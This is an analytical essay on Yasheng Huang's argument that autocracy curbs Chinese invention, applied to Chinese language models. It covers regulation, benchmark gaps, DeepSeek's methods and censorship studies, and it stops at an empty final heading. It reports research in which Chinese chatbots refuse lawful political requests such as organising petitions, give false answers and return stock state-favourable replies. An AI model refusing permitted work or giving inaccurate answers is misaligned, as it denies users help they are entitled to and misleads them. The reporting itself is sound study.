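# Yasheng Huang on autocracy, censorship and the limits of Chinese AI progress

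## Huang's account of autocracy and invention in China

Yasheng Huang, a political economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that Chinese autocracy is good at scaling up and spreading existing technologies but poor at producing new ideas. He built the argument on Chinese history, from the first empires to the present leadership. It gained a new application in late 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce and analyse language). Chinese laboratories compete with American ones to build such models, and the Chinese state censors text heavily. The field is therefore a fairly direct test of whether a state can police ideas and still lead in a technology that depends on them.

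Huang was born in Beijing, studied at Harvard and now holds the Epoch Foundation professorship at MIT's business school, according to MIT Sloan's *Yasheng Huang*. His main statement of the argument is *The Rise and Fall of the EAST*, which Yale University Press published in 2023. EAST stands for exams, autocracy, stability and technology, and Huang traces the other three to the exams. In a talk that March, summarised in LSE's *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023), he argued that autocracy and ideological homogeneity held back Chinese technology in the past and threaten to do so again. In March 2025 he joined the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis as a non-resident honorary senior fellow, working on China's economy and technology.

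### Scale and scope

Huang frames his argument in terms of scale and scope. Scale is a system's capacity for uniformity, such as having one party and one ideology. Scope is its capacity to hold diversity, such as competing ideas, parties, firms and centres of power. A factory that makes a billion identical nails has scale, and so does a government that can put $100 billion behind a single industrial policy. Huang told the podcaster Kaiser Kuo, in The China Project's *The Rise and Fall of the EAST*, that a country needs both. He thinks the United States has plenty of scope but too little scale, and that this is why Americans cannot agree on climate change, gun control or masks in a pandemic. In his view, India also leans too far towards scope, while China has too much scale.

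Huang admits that finding the right balance is "a bit of a guesswork", which is a weakness in his account. Without a way to measure the balance, one can explain any Chinese success or failure by saying that there was enough scope or too little. This problem affects his account of the boom years from 1978 to 2018, which he credits partly to freedoms that China borrowed from abroad. It affects his work on imperial China less, because there he can check his claim against a number.

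### The keju

Yang Jian, founder of the Sui dynasty, set up the keju, the imperial civil service examination, in 587, and the Qing court abolished it in 1905. Women could never take it. Earlier rulers had also examined candidates for office, but irregularly, often by interview, and usually on someone's recommendation. The Sui made the examination systematic and admitted many more men without a recommendation. Wu Zetian, the only woman to rule China as emperor, later made a final examination in the palace a regular practice. Zhu Yuanzhang, who founded the Ming dynasty in the fourteenth century, paid for some 2,300 preparatory schools in a country with about 2,400 administrative units.

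The imperial examinations had provincial, metropolitan and palace rounds, and seem to have been fair until the last. In the first two, examiners did not know whose paper they were marking, and scribes recopied the scripts so that nobody could recognise the handwriting. Huang explained in ChinaTalk's *Autocracy and Stagnation* that he and Clair Yang, of the University of Washington, found no effect of family background on marks in those rounds. In the palace round, where the emperor presided and knew who the candidates were, men from wealthy families did worse. The records do not show who owned land, so Huang and Yang used the number of a man's wives and concubines as a sign of wealth. They suspect that emperors were keeping out people with power bases of their own, though Huang offers this only as a hypothesis.

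An ambitious boy therefore had only one way to advance, which was to pass the keju exams and join the imperial bureaucracy. Preparation took years, because candidates had to memorise a Confucian curriculum of 300,000 or 400,000 characters. Huang thinks that this length made the curriculum a good filter for ability and commitment, and that preparation used up time and energy that might have gone into other ideas. The keju thus contributed to scale in two ways, by giving the ablest men the same career and the same beliefs.

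In Conversations with Tyler's *Yasheng Huang on the Development of the Chinese State* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Huang why the many clever people whom the exams did not draw in had not built a civil society. Huang answered that the exams' norms reached far beyond the few who passed, because people at the bottom also hoped to become officials. He added that the people likeliest to come up with a new religion or a new way of organising politics were the ones the keju had made alike. This argument works better for philosophy and politics than for technology, because many premodern inventions came from craftsmen, who did not need a Confucian education. Bi Sheng, who invented movable type in the 1040s, was a commoner.

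Huang argues that the keju left China without independent centres of thought. China had religions, merchants and educated men, but no church, guild or university that ran its own finances and could stand up to the state. He contrasts Henry VIII of England, who had to fight the Pope to end his marriage, with a near-contemporary, the late Ming emperor Wanli, who met resistance only over his wish to make his third son heir. That resistance came from his own bureaucrats.

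Huang also gives the keju considerable credit. Mass-producing electric cars or solar panels requires workers of consistent skill, and he told ChinaTalk that the keju contributed critically to that consistency. He has since extended the point to AI. In a passage that MIT Sloan quotes, he says he does not think it would be an exaggeration to trace Chinese AI capabilities and Math Olympiad trophies to 1,300 years of problem sets. His theory therefore does not imply that China should be bad at every aspect of AI.

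The favourable half of the verdict has less evidence behind it than the critical half. The keju ended more than a century ago, and mass schooling is a much more direct cause of a factory worker's skills. Huang links the keju to modern skills through literacy at home. Mothers prepared their sons from the age of three or four and so, he says, had to read and write themselves. Yet he had told Cowen that the spillover from men to women was not large, and that Chinese literacy stagnated in the nineteenth century partly because the system served only males. He also points out that many of the twentieth century's economic miracles happened in East Asian societies with a keju legacy. Japan fits that pattern awkwardly because, by his own account, it had dropped its version of the examination by about the thirteenth century.

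### Counting inventions

Joseph Needham was a Cambridge biochemist who became a historian of Chinese science. He and his colleagues published their findings in 27 volumes. In 1969 he asked why China, so far ahead in technology for so long, did not have its own industrial revolution, which scholars now call the Needham question. Needham thought China's decline began around the sixteenth or seventeenth century. Huang objects that he chose this date without quantitative evidence.

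Huang and several Chinese academics counted Chinese inventions. The American and Chinese national science foundations both turned down their applications, so Huang raised private money. Over six years, with some 40 research assistants, the team digitised the inventions in Needham's volumes and added others that Chinese historians of science had recorded. The database has more than 10,000 entries, dating from the fifth century BCE to the end of the nineteenth century CE. The team then compared the number of inventions per person in each era, using Chinese historians' existing population estimates for each dynasty.

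Dividing the number of inventions by population matters because a populous era can produce more inventions and still be less inventive. In a hypothetical example, two eras are equally long. China is divided in the first, with 50 million people and 200 inventions, and unified in the second, with 100 million people and 300 inventions. The second era produces 50% more inventions, but only 3 per million people compared with 4 per million in the first, so the divided era is more inventive by Huang's measure.

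Huang reports that Chinese invention actually peaked during the Han–Sui interregnum, the period of political fragmentation from 220 to the late sixth century. Rival kingdoms fought and replaced one another, people moved between them, and Confucianism had to compete with Buddhism and other schools. Huang calls it China's European moment, because Europe was similarly fragmented after the fall of Rome. If he is right, the decline began about a thousand years earlier than Needham supposed. He made the same case in a September 2025 talk. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's announcement of the talk, *Reframing the Needham Question* (2025), dates the start of a substantial decline to the late sixth century and gives the keju an important role in it.

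### The Song dynasty

Ilari Mäkelä, who co-hosted the ChinaTalk interview, raised the Song dynasty (960–1279) with Huang as an apparent counterexample. The Song ruled a unified empire and ran the keju, yet it is credited with the compass, gunpowder and printing. Mäkelä also cited Shen Kuo, a Song polymath with a reputation close to Leonardo's, and said that many people see the Song as the real European moment.

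Huang concedes that the Song is a challenge to the thesis. He and his co-authors have built a measure of each invention's importance, and he says the interregnum still ranks first when major inventions count for more. He says it produced advances in pure mathematics and other important things that are less famous than the compass. He grants that the Song's lively commerce may have helped its inventors, but thinks commerce under political restriction can advance technology only so far.

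This reply has some merit, because fame is a poor guide to importance, and the "four great inventions" (the three above, plus paper) owe part of their fame to modern politics. The dissertation *The Four Great Inventions* traces the list from a 1939 narrative by Mao through the popular press of the early 1950s to Deng Xiaoping. But the result depends on how many minor devices are counted as equal to gunpowder, and a large enough weight on gunpowder would presumably put the Song first. Huang has promised the details in a book on the Needham question, which MIT Sloan still lists as under contract with Princeton University Press. Until readers can vary the weights themselves, they can't test the result.

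The oldest printed book with a date, a copy of the Diamond Sutra, comes from 868, under the Tang dynasty, so at least some of the credit for printing belongs before the Song. Moving an invention from the Song to the Tang does not affect Huang's main comparison, because both dynasties came after the keju began in the late sixth century. The result would change only if an invention were redated from one side of that period to the other.

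### From correlation to cause

Huang's descriptions of the finding vary in strength. Harvard's *Reframing the Needham Question* (2024), the abstract of another of his talks, says the findings, "if valid", may revise settled views. SCCEI's *Lessons of History* (2023) reports that at Stanford he described the decline as correlated with, and potentially causally linked to, the rise of empires and ideological conformity. The cautious wording is right, and some of the difficulties exist whether or not the link is causal.

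The database consists of inventions listed by Needham or other historians. When Kuo raised this, Huang replied, "I have no independent capability to second-guess Needham." In a 2024 review, *Debin Ma considers the modern and ancient historical roots...*, the Oxford economic historian Debin Ma calls the database an amalgam of disparate inventions, varying definitions and indeterminate categories, and expects the conclusion to leave some professional historians "gasping for air". It is hard to say whether the errors favour early or late periods. Fewer texts survive from early periods, which should hide early inventions and make Huang's early peak more impressive. But a catalogue of firsts favours early periods, since a society can invent the wheelbarrow only once and later improvements may not be listed.

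Huang's second indicator, built by other researchers, measures how often later writers referred to the texts of each era. The interregnum scored highest. Older texts have had more time to be referred to, so this measure is also biased towards early periods, but that cannot explain why the interregnum scored higher than the centuries before it.

The population figures worry me less as arithmetic than as history, one might say, but the arithmetic is bad enough.

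In the invented example above, suppose that officials in the divided era missed 20 million people, so that the population was 70 million rather than 50 million. The rate drops from 4 per million to under 3, and the unified era now has the higher rate. Premodern governments counted people mainly to tax them, and one would expect their counts to fall short during a civil war. Real deaths also distort the rate. If war kills a fifth of the population and the number of inventions stays the same, inventions per head rise by a quarter.

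War is also a rival explanation. Kuo pointed out in The China Project that fighting was constant in China's fragmented eras, and that armies want new technology. Huang accepted the correlation but replied that demand for weapons does not create the people who can invent them, and that the Manhattan Project needed Jewish scientists whom Hitler had driven out. He also mentioned the Five Dynasties and Ten Kingdoms, a later period of division that lasted 53 years and brought no burst of invention. He said ideology had already closed by then, but called this a weaker defence because the period was so short. A better test would separate military from civilian inventions and see whether the interregnum leads in both. Huang told Kuo in 2023 that his team planned to do this.

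Even if competition between states drove invention, freedom may not have contributed. Richard J. Smith, in a 2022 letter to Inference, cites the historian Peter Perdue's argument that modern science in the West grew out of militarism and rivalry among early modern European states, which were themselves autocratic. On that view, several competing autocracies would be enough, and Huang would need to separate two things that his notion of scope combines, rivalry between governments and liberty within them.

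The timing is also a problem. The Stanford summary dates the peak era of invention from the fourth century BCE to the sixth century CE, followed by a first decline until the thirteenth century and a second until the twentieth. But the Qin and Han dynasties ruled a unified China for more than four centuries of the peak era, from 221 BCE to 220 CE. Political unity alone evidently did not stop the Chinese from inventing, though the rate of invention may well have been lower then than in the interregnum.

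Huang can answer that the Qin and Han had no keju, and his account fits the second decline well. The examination curriculum began to narrow under the Song and was narrowest under the Mongol Yuan dynasty, roughly when that decline begins. The first decline is harder for him to explain. The early keju was loose, Buddhism flourished alongside it for generations, and Huang himself thinks the Tang balanced scale and scope well. He also told Cowen that Japan modernised with something like the early Chinese system, before it became watertight. If a loose examination did Japan so little harm, it is not obvious why one would have started a decline in sixth-century China.

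Huang's team also found that a substantial share of inventors were on the government payroll, which bears on why invention declined. He says the decline came when the conditions for scope disappeared. If state support held up while invention fell, a lack of money or organisation did not cause the decline. This is the closest the historical work comes to varying scope while holding scale steady, and the full evidence would be worth seeing.

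Ma's other criticisms concern the keju itself. Huang says that the system decayed under the Qing, partly because the court sold titles. Ma answers that the Qing had made it a nearly perfect tool of political indoctrination, and that the sale of titles got out of hand only during the Taiping Rebellion. This correction helps Huang's case on invention, because it means the keju was most effective when China was least inventive. Ma's warning about determinism, however, does not help Huang's case. Institutions can last for centuries without determining what a country does next, and Ma thinks that nobody can explain China's major changes of direction by events inside China alone. He attributes the reforms of the 1980s partly to the shock of seeing Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore grow rich.

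## How political control is said to hold back Chinese language models

Huang has said far less about AI than about imperial China, and most of the argument that political control holds back Chinese language models comes from other people. His clearest remarks on AI date from December 2018, about four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In *China vs. the US*, an interview for MIT Technology Review, Knight (2018) asked Huang where China led in technology. Huang said China was "surging ahead" in AI and big data. He explained that these fields suited the government's politics and that Chinese developers could proceed without privacy complaints or regulatory constraints. He expected China to advance in anything that needs a lot of capital and serves the state's political objectives, such as quantum computing and perhaps microchips.

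This was a reasonable view at the time. China received 48% of the world's AI equity investment in 2017, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and much of the AI then in use, such as face recognition, helped the state watch people. In a 2023 essay on interest.co.nz, the economist Stephen Roach faulted the investor Kai-Fu Lee for predicting Chinese leadership in AI without foreseeing large language models, a criticism that also applies to Huang's remarks.

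Huang's later interviews and essays mostly do not address the subject. When he spoke to Tyler Cowen in January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT came out, they discussed China's weak productivity growth but not AI. His September 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs, *China's economic slowdown was inevitable*, does not mention AI either. In the passage that MIT Sloan quotes, he praises Chinese AI capabilities and traces them to 1,300 years of problem sets. No statement by him on ChatGPT, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek or the censorship of language models has been found in English or Chinese, though one may exist.

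### Borrowed scope

One can still build an argument about language models out of Huang's general one. It has four premises:

1. New ideas need scope.
2. After 1978, China borrowed scope from Hong Kong, foreign capital and research ties with the West.
3. Xi Jinping's government is taking that scope away.
4. Language models are especially exposed to the loss, because they work on language and ideas.

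Huang holds the first three premises. The premise about language models is an inference from his work, and so is the conclusion that Chinese models will be worse than they could have been.

Huang gives his fullest account of how Chinese companies borrowed Hong Kong's institutions in *How to Kill Chinese Dynamism*, an August 2023 essay that the Taipei Times (2023) reprinted. China has neither the rule of law nor a market-based financial system, yet it produced many successful start-ups. Huang's explanation is that Chinese entrepreneurs used Hong Kong's courts and capital markets instead. The computer maker Lenovo began in 1984 under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but a Hong Kong firm put HK$900,000 into a joint venture with it in 1988, and Lenovo listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in 1994. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the face-recognition company SenseTime both registered in Hong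 Kong. Huang thinks that without Hong Kong next door, Lenovo could not have developed as it did, even if China had the same banks and engineers.

The economist Eswar Prasad argued in 2019 that Hong Kong no longer mattered much, because its economy had fallen from a fifth of the size of China's in 1997 to a thirtieth in 2018. Huang replied that one might as well call the US Constitution useless because it has no GDP. His reply answers the point about size well, but several companies on his list registered in the Cayman Islands or the British Virgin Islands, which Beijing does not govern. Companies may therefore still be able to register outside Beijing's control despite the loss of Hong Kong's autonomy.

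In the same essay, Huang distinguishes invention from innovation, by which he means taking inventions to market, and says that imperial China had invention without innovation. The courts and stock exchange that Hong Kong supplied help mainly with innovation. International scientific exchange is more relevant to explaining new ideas. Huang told The China Project that globalisation and this exchange accelerated after 1989, and he agreed with his host that they gave China enough scope until about 2018.

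Mazzocco and Barocas (2024) report in *China's Post-Reform Trajectory* that Huang dates the end of the reform era to 2018, when China removed the presidential term limit from its constitution. Hong Kong's National Security Law followed in 2020. In July 2021 a court sentenced the agriculture billionaire Sun Dawu to 18 years in prison, ostensibly over land regulations but, in Huang's view, for speaking out. Huang also cites capital outflows of $49 billion in August 2023.

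Huang's theory does allow for some kinds of success without political freedom. He told The China Project that China's reform-era economy resembled a company whose headquarters sets strategy and leaves the details to several competing divisions, whereas the Soviet economy gave each task to a single specialised unit. China had economic scope under political scale, and Huang thinks appropriate control from the centre helped this work. Several AI companies competing under a state that censors them all would fit this description rather well.

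Language models may be especially exposed to political control, depending on how they fit the state's objectives. They need a lot of capital, which by Huang's 2018 reasoning should favour China, but their political fit is mixed. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes generative AI as both a threat to the Communist Party's control over information and a central part of its technological competition with the United States. Unlike face-recognition systems, which help the police monitor people, chatbots give the public text that no official has read.

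### Censored training data

A language model learns from text, so a state that removes text from circulation also changes what the model can learn. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared this to a person who reads only "a censored set of books". In remarks that Democracy Digest reproduces, he said that interactions between those books might still produce flawed or politically sensitive information. For example, a model could connect a harmless text about a public square with another about the events of a year in a way that a censor would not allow.

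Ding's comparison therefore supports the worry that the model will know less. It also supports a worry that concerns the censors more, which is that cleaning the data will not make the model safe for them.

Missing data can hamper censorship itself, because algorithms learn to recognise forbidden speech from examples, and a country that deletes such speech has fewer of them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers whether authoritarian governments could fill the gap with posts from X or Facebook. Such posts help only partly, because the coded language that people use on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat may not resemble political talk elsewhere. In studies that simulated this remedy, it did not make up for the bias in the domestic data.

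Missing political text would probably damage a model's answers about recent history, law and public affairs much more than its answers about mathematics or code. Political argument is a small part of the training text, and censors rarely object to programming manuals or geometry proofs. A general loss of ability would require some further mechanism, which the analogy with a reader of censored books does not provide.

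### Rules on outputs

Jordan Schneider and Nicholas Welch made the best-known early version of the argument about outputs in Foreign Policy (March 2023). They wrote that China's AI ambitions would collide with its censorship regime. In their view, the party puts control of information ahead of innovation, which could "dramatically hinder the development and rollout" of language models and leave China a step behind the West. They argued that Xi would have to choose between keeping up technologically and avoiding short-term unrest. One early example was the Chinese chatbot ChatYuan, which had suspended its service by mid-February, according to Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China’s online censorship?* (2023).

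In April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published draft rules on generative AI that emphasised "socialist core values". The headline of Cai's South China Morning Post report, *AI developers must 'learn to dance with shackles on'*, gives a fair idea of how the industry's position looked. The draft required providers to prevent fake information, which no one can guarantee because language models sometimes make things up. It also gave providers three months to retrain a model after learning that it produced content that had become illegal.

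Many experts proposed changes, according to China Policy's *juggling inhibition and incentive in AI*, and the final Interim Measures of July 2023 were milder. Asia Society's account identifies several differences:

| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research and non-public use | No explicit exemption | Explicitly exempt |
| Illegal content | Retrain the model within three months | No fixed deadline; other ways of filtering also count |
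| False information | Prevent it | Improve transparency and reduce harmful false information |

The exemption for research matters most for Huang's argument. A laboratory can train a model, experiment on it and use it internally without satisfying the regulator. The political requirements apply when it offers the model to the public. The exemption therefore weakens Schneider and Welch's prediction about development more than their prediction about rollout. However, a company that hopes to sell a model presumably considers the regulator when choosing training data.

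Under these measures and two earlier sets of rules, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must:

- keep content contrary to "core socialist values" out of the service;
- pass a security review and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, with a self-assessment;
- label synthetic content;
- acquire training data legally and protect any personal information in it; and
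- disclose information that affects users' trust and choices, which may include details of the training data.

Developers must in practice exclude politically sensitive data from training and build filters to block prohibited outputs, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. The state is less demanding about other harms. For instance, the measures prohibit algorithmic discrimination but leave companies to check for it themselves.

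These duties cost money, but the cost may fall over time. *The party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that the Chinese Communist Party had encouraged a market in AI censorship tools, which makes compliance easier and cheaper. A large company can buy such tools or build its own. The burden could be heavier for the students and hobbyists who contribute to open-source models, whose code or trained parameters others can download and modify. Asia Society notes that the measures do not distinguish these developers from companies that sell access to a model, and warns that this could hamper innovation. If Huang is right that new ideas come from having many independent centres, the measures may do more damage by burdening these developers than by burdening large companies.

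### A narrower research climate

Huang comes closest to the AI debate when he discusses research. In *Why China Stopped Liberalizing*, a ChinaTalk interview from before the November 2024 American election, he said he was concerned about China's "constricted political and ideological environment". He said the leaders after 1989 had globalised research and education and that China was now moving away from that, but he did not apply the point to AI.

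Huang thinks Beijing pays too much attention to industrial policy and high technology, and too little to grassroots entrepreneurship. The Chinese government is also not the only one cutting research ties. In 2018 he warned that tighter American immigration rules would disrupt research at MIT, much of which involves Chinese students and professors, and he expected the rules to hurt the United States more than China.

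Some Chinese researchers have also criticised the climate in which they work. In a speech described by the China Media Project, an AI researcher named Zhu said that media narratives, investment patterns and government initiatives gave a distorted picture of progress. He thought China's "own limited understanding" was a greater obstacle than foreign restrictions on technology. State media seem to have ignored the speech. Democracies also have the kind of hype Zhu complained about, but it is harder to correct where official media prefer good news.

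Some explanations for China's late start do not involve political control. In *China's ChatGPT quandary the result of a lack of vision*, Jiang reports that a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences blamed a shortage of visionary leaders and funding. Chinese AI received a lot of money in 2017, so the shortage was presumably of funds for this kind of work. In an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, discussed why Chinese firms settle for copying and commercialisation over "hardcore innovation". He hoped that his company would encourage others to do more. The distinction matters because one company's example can break a habit of copying but cannot remove a censorship law.

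### Cautious founders and investors

A founder who fears arrest or confiscation has less reason to start an expensive project that may take years to pay off. Huang makes this argument about the economy in general, and wrote in Foreign Affairs that Chinese entrepreneurs had become reluctant to invest and were trying to move their capital abroad. Li Yuan, a New York Times columnist, applied a similar idea to language models in February 2023. She reported that technology entrepreneurs were asking whether China had become less friendly to innovation, in a column that The Straits Times also ran, as *Why China didn't invent ChatGPT* (2023).

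OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, when Huang still thought that China was surging ahead. The Chinese government's crackdown on technology companies didn't begin until 2020. Fear of the crackdown may explain why Chinese companies were slow to respond to OpenAI's progress, but it cannot explain why none of them released such a model before OpenAI did.

This kind of pressure is also easier to reverse than censorship. The political scientist Jennifer Lind writes in Asialink's *How China achieved innovation without freedom* that the government has eased up considerably on the technology sector since 2023. In *DeepSeek’s success challenges assumptions about Chinese tech companies*, Sun and Zhang (2025) thought DeepSeek's success would signal to Beijing that excessive control kills innovation. A government can leave its entrepreneurs alone for economic reasons while continuing to censor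 what their chatbots tell the public.

### How strong is the claim?

People who say that autocracy holds back Chinese AI may mean that China cannot build frontier models (those among the most capable at a given date), that it can follow others' advances but not originate its own, or only that it achieves less than it would if it were freer. Evidence against one of these claims does not necessarily refute the others.

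Huang's words do not support the claim that China cannot build frontier models. He praised its progress in AI in 2018 and has since credited the imperial examinations with contributing to its abilities. Guo and Xu (2026) present a similar-sounding thesis in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*, but they blame economic governance, weak demand, overcapacity and deflation. A country with those problems could build excellent models and still gain less from them than its rivals.

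ITIF, an American technology think tank, says in *The World's Innovation Fire-Breathing Dragon* (2024) that the prevailing view among scholars of the Chinese economy is that China will be "at best a fast follower". Huang partly agrees. His history of invention suggests the same, and in 2018 he said it was probably right, as a general description, that China parrots American intellectual property, but he immediately added that China was producing some of its own.

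The scholar Huang Ping takes a more favourable view of the same pattern. His September 2025 essay, presented in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, argues that the Chinese tradition's emphasis on application over breakthroughs has strengths as well as weaknesses. Yasheng Huang could accept some of that, since he also credits China with scaling technologies well, but the two disagree about whether the shortage of breakthroughs is a defect.

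Huang's writing best supports the claim that China achieves less than it would with more freedom. He regularly compares China with a freer version of itself. For example, he told Mazzocco that subsidies now do Chinese companies more harm than good and that the companies would be competitive without them. George Magnus, an economist who writes about China, makes the corresponding claim about AI. In *China's innovation paradox* (2025), he calls DeepSeek an island of excellence and says that the lack of greater political freedom limits what Chinese AI innovators can achieve.

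Lind believes that China has reached the technological frontier, but even she could agree that political control holds it back somewhat. She argues that "smart authoritarianism" balances economic objectives against the regime's survival and does not try to maximise growth. She and Huang would then disagree about how much control holds China back, which is difficult to measure because nobody can observe a freer China. The four channels still suggest where to look for evidence. If censored data are the main problem, Chinese models should do worse on politics than on mathematics. If output rules are the main problem, public chatbots should lag behind the models that laboratories use internally. If the main problem is frightened investors, funding should have recovered as the crackdown eased.

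## The argument tested against Chinese AI since 2023

### The gap between the best models

The claim that China cannot build frontier models is the easiest to check, because several organisations rank models from both countries. Their rankings all show that the gap has narrowed since 2023, but they differ on whether it has closed.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". It compares them using Arena ratings, which are based on people's choices between models' answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 led in May 2023 with a rating above 1,300, as Fortune (2026) reports. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and by March 2026 Anthropic's top model led by 2.7%, according to Business Today (2026).

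That percentage is hard to interpret because such ratings have an arbitrary zero. If the leader's rating was about 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points. By the usual formula, the leader would then win about 56% of its comparisons with the runner-up. People chatting with the two models would barely notice the difference, but it could matter in harder work.

The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, finds a larger gap. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

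Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between each major open-weight model's release and the day a public proprietary model first reached the same score. Kimi, in the table below, is a model family from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Model | Country | Weights released | Days behind at release |
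|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | December 2026 | 175 |

Each figure is the model's smallest lag, since the lag grows until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Raschka notes that American laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with private models. However, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American one.

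Good scores do not guarantee that a model is useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote that no one had used R1 for economically valuable work. But they thought Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

China's best public models are a few months behind the West's, so China can build frontier models in any ordinary sense of the term. Huang never denied that it could. Schneider and Welch predicted that censorship would leave China a step behind the West. China has remained behind so far, though censorship may not be the reason.

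### New ideas or refinements

If Chinese laboratories only follow other people's advances, one would expect a short, persistent lag. But they have also published methods that others now use.

A language model keeps a record of the earlier words in a conversation to avoid processing them again, and this record takes up more memory as the text grows. In May 2024 DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses the record. DeepSeek reported that its V2 model needed 93.3% less memory for the record than its previous large model.

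DeepSeek also simplified reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. A standard method that OpenAI published in 2017 trains a second model to estimate what score to expect. In February 2024 DeepSeek's researchers removed the second model. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares each with the group:

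advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a model attempts a problem four times and is right once, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average score is 0.25, which gives the right answer an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong answer an advantage of about −0.6. Training then makes the right answer more likely.

DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1. For an experimental version, R1-Zero, it applied reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning the model on worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. OpenAI had already shown with its o1 model in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could produce strong reasoning, but it had not published its method.

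Latent attention and GRPO each refine one part of an existing design. R1-Zero is closer to a new idea, though DeepSeek knew from o1 that something similar worked. American companies took the larger steps first, including the transformer (the design behind nearly all language models), ChatGPT and o1. This supports a moderate version of the second claim, that China has originated less, but not that it originates nothing. If someone counted AI inventions the way Huang's team counted historical ones, GRPO would presumably have its own entry.

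At least one major idea in modern AI came from Beijing. In 2015 four researchers at Microsoft's laboratory there published residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its result to its input. This made it possible to train much deeper networks, and transformers use the same technique. The researchers had studied in China, but their employer was American, and they did the work when China, on Huang's account, was still borrowing scope from abroad. This is only one case, but it fits his theory better than it fits the idea that Chinese education prevents original work.

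Chinese laboratories also borrow from American ones through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. A laboratory can't distil a model that does not exist yet, so heavy reliance on distillation would tend to keep its models slightly behind. One could call distillation a new form of borrowed scope, although Huang has not said so.

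### What Chinese models will not say

The third claim, that China achieves less than it would with more freedom, is true only if political control affects the models and makes them worse. There is plenty of evidence that it affects them.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models, most of them from 2023, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the topics from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages the government had blocked. They generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

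Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the American models' range.

Censored training data probably do not explain most of the refusals. Pan and Xu found that changing the language mattered much less than changing the model's country of origin, whereas if training data were the main cause, Chinese models should refuse much less often in English. The gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study from before the generative AI rules took effect in August 2023. That suggests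 the rules matter, but ChatGLM also came out of a university, and Pan and Xu warn that their study does not establish a cause.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on newer models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the cities and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests when the setting was China, 24.0% when it was a foreign democracy and 28.5% when it was fictional. Four American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, refusing 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign democracy.

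The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising people. They refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise support for the government, compared with 41.7% of requests that only criticised it. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to distinguish these categories, three of the four could do so, and they correctly labelled 95.2% of the plain criticism as non-mobilising. Their refusals therefore do not come from misunderstanding the request.

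Developers can build censorship into the model itself. For *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues collected about 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and that three American models did not flag as harmful. R1 censored them even when the researchers ran it on their own machines. It typically skipped its usual reasoning and, in 97.3% of these cases, gave a stock answer favourable to China.

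Better reasoning has not made the models less censored. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all six Chinese models tested failed a small benchmark about Taiwan's sovereignty. R1 scored 0 out of 10 in Chinese, while DeepSeek's earlier and less capable chat model scored 5.

Chinese censorship also affects American models to some extent. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that researchers got more Beijing-friendly answers from GPT-4o and Claude Opus in Chinese than in English. To the extent that this difference comes from Chinese text on the internet, censored data are a problem for laboratories in both countries.

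### Whether censorship costs ability

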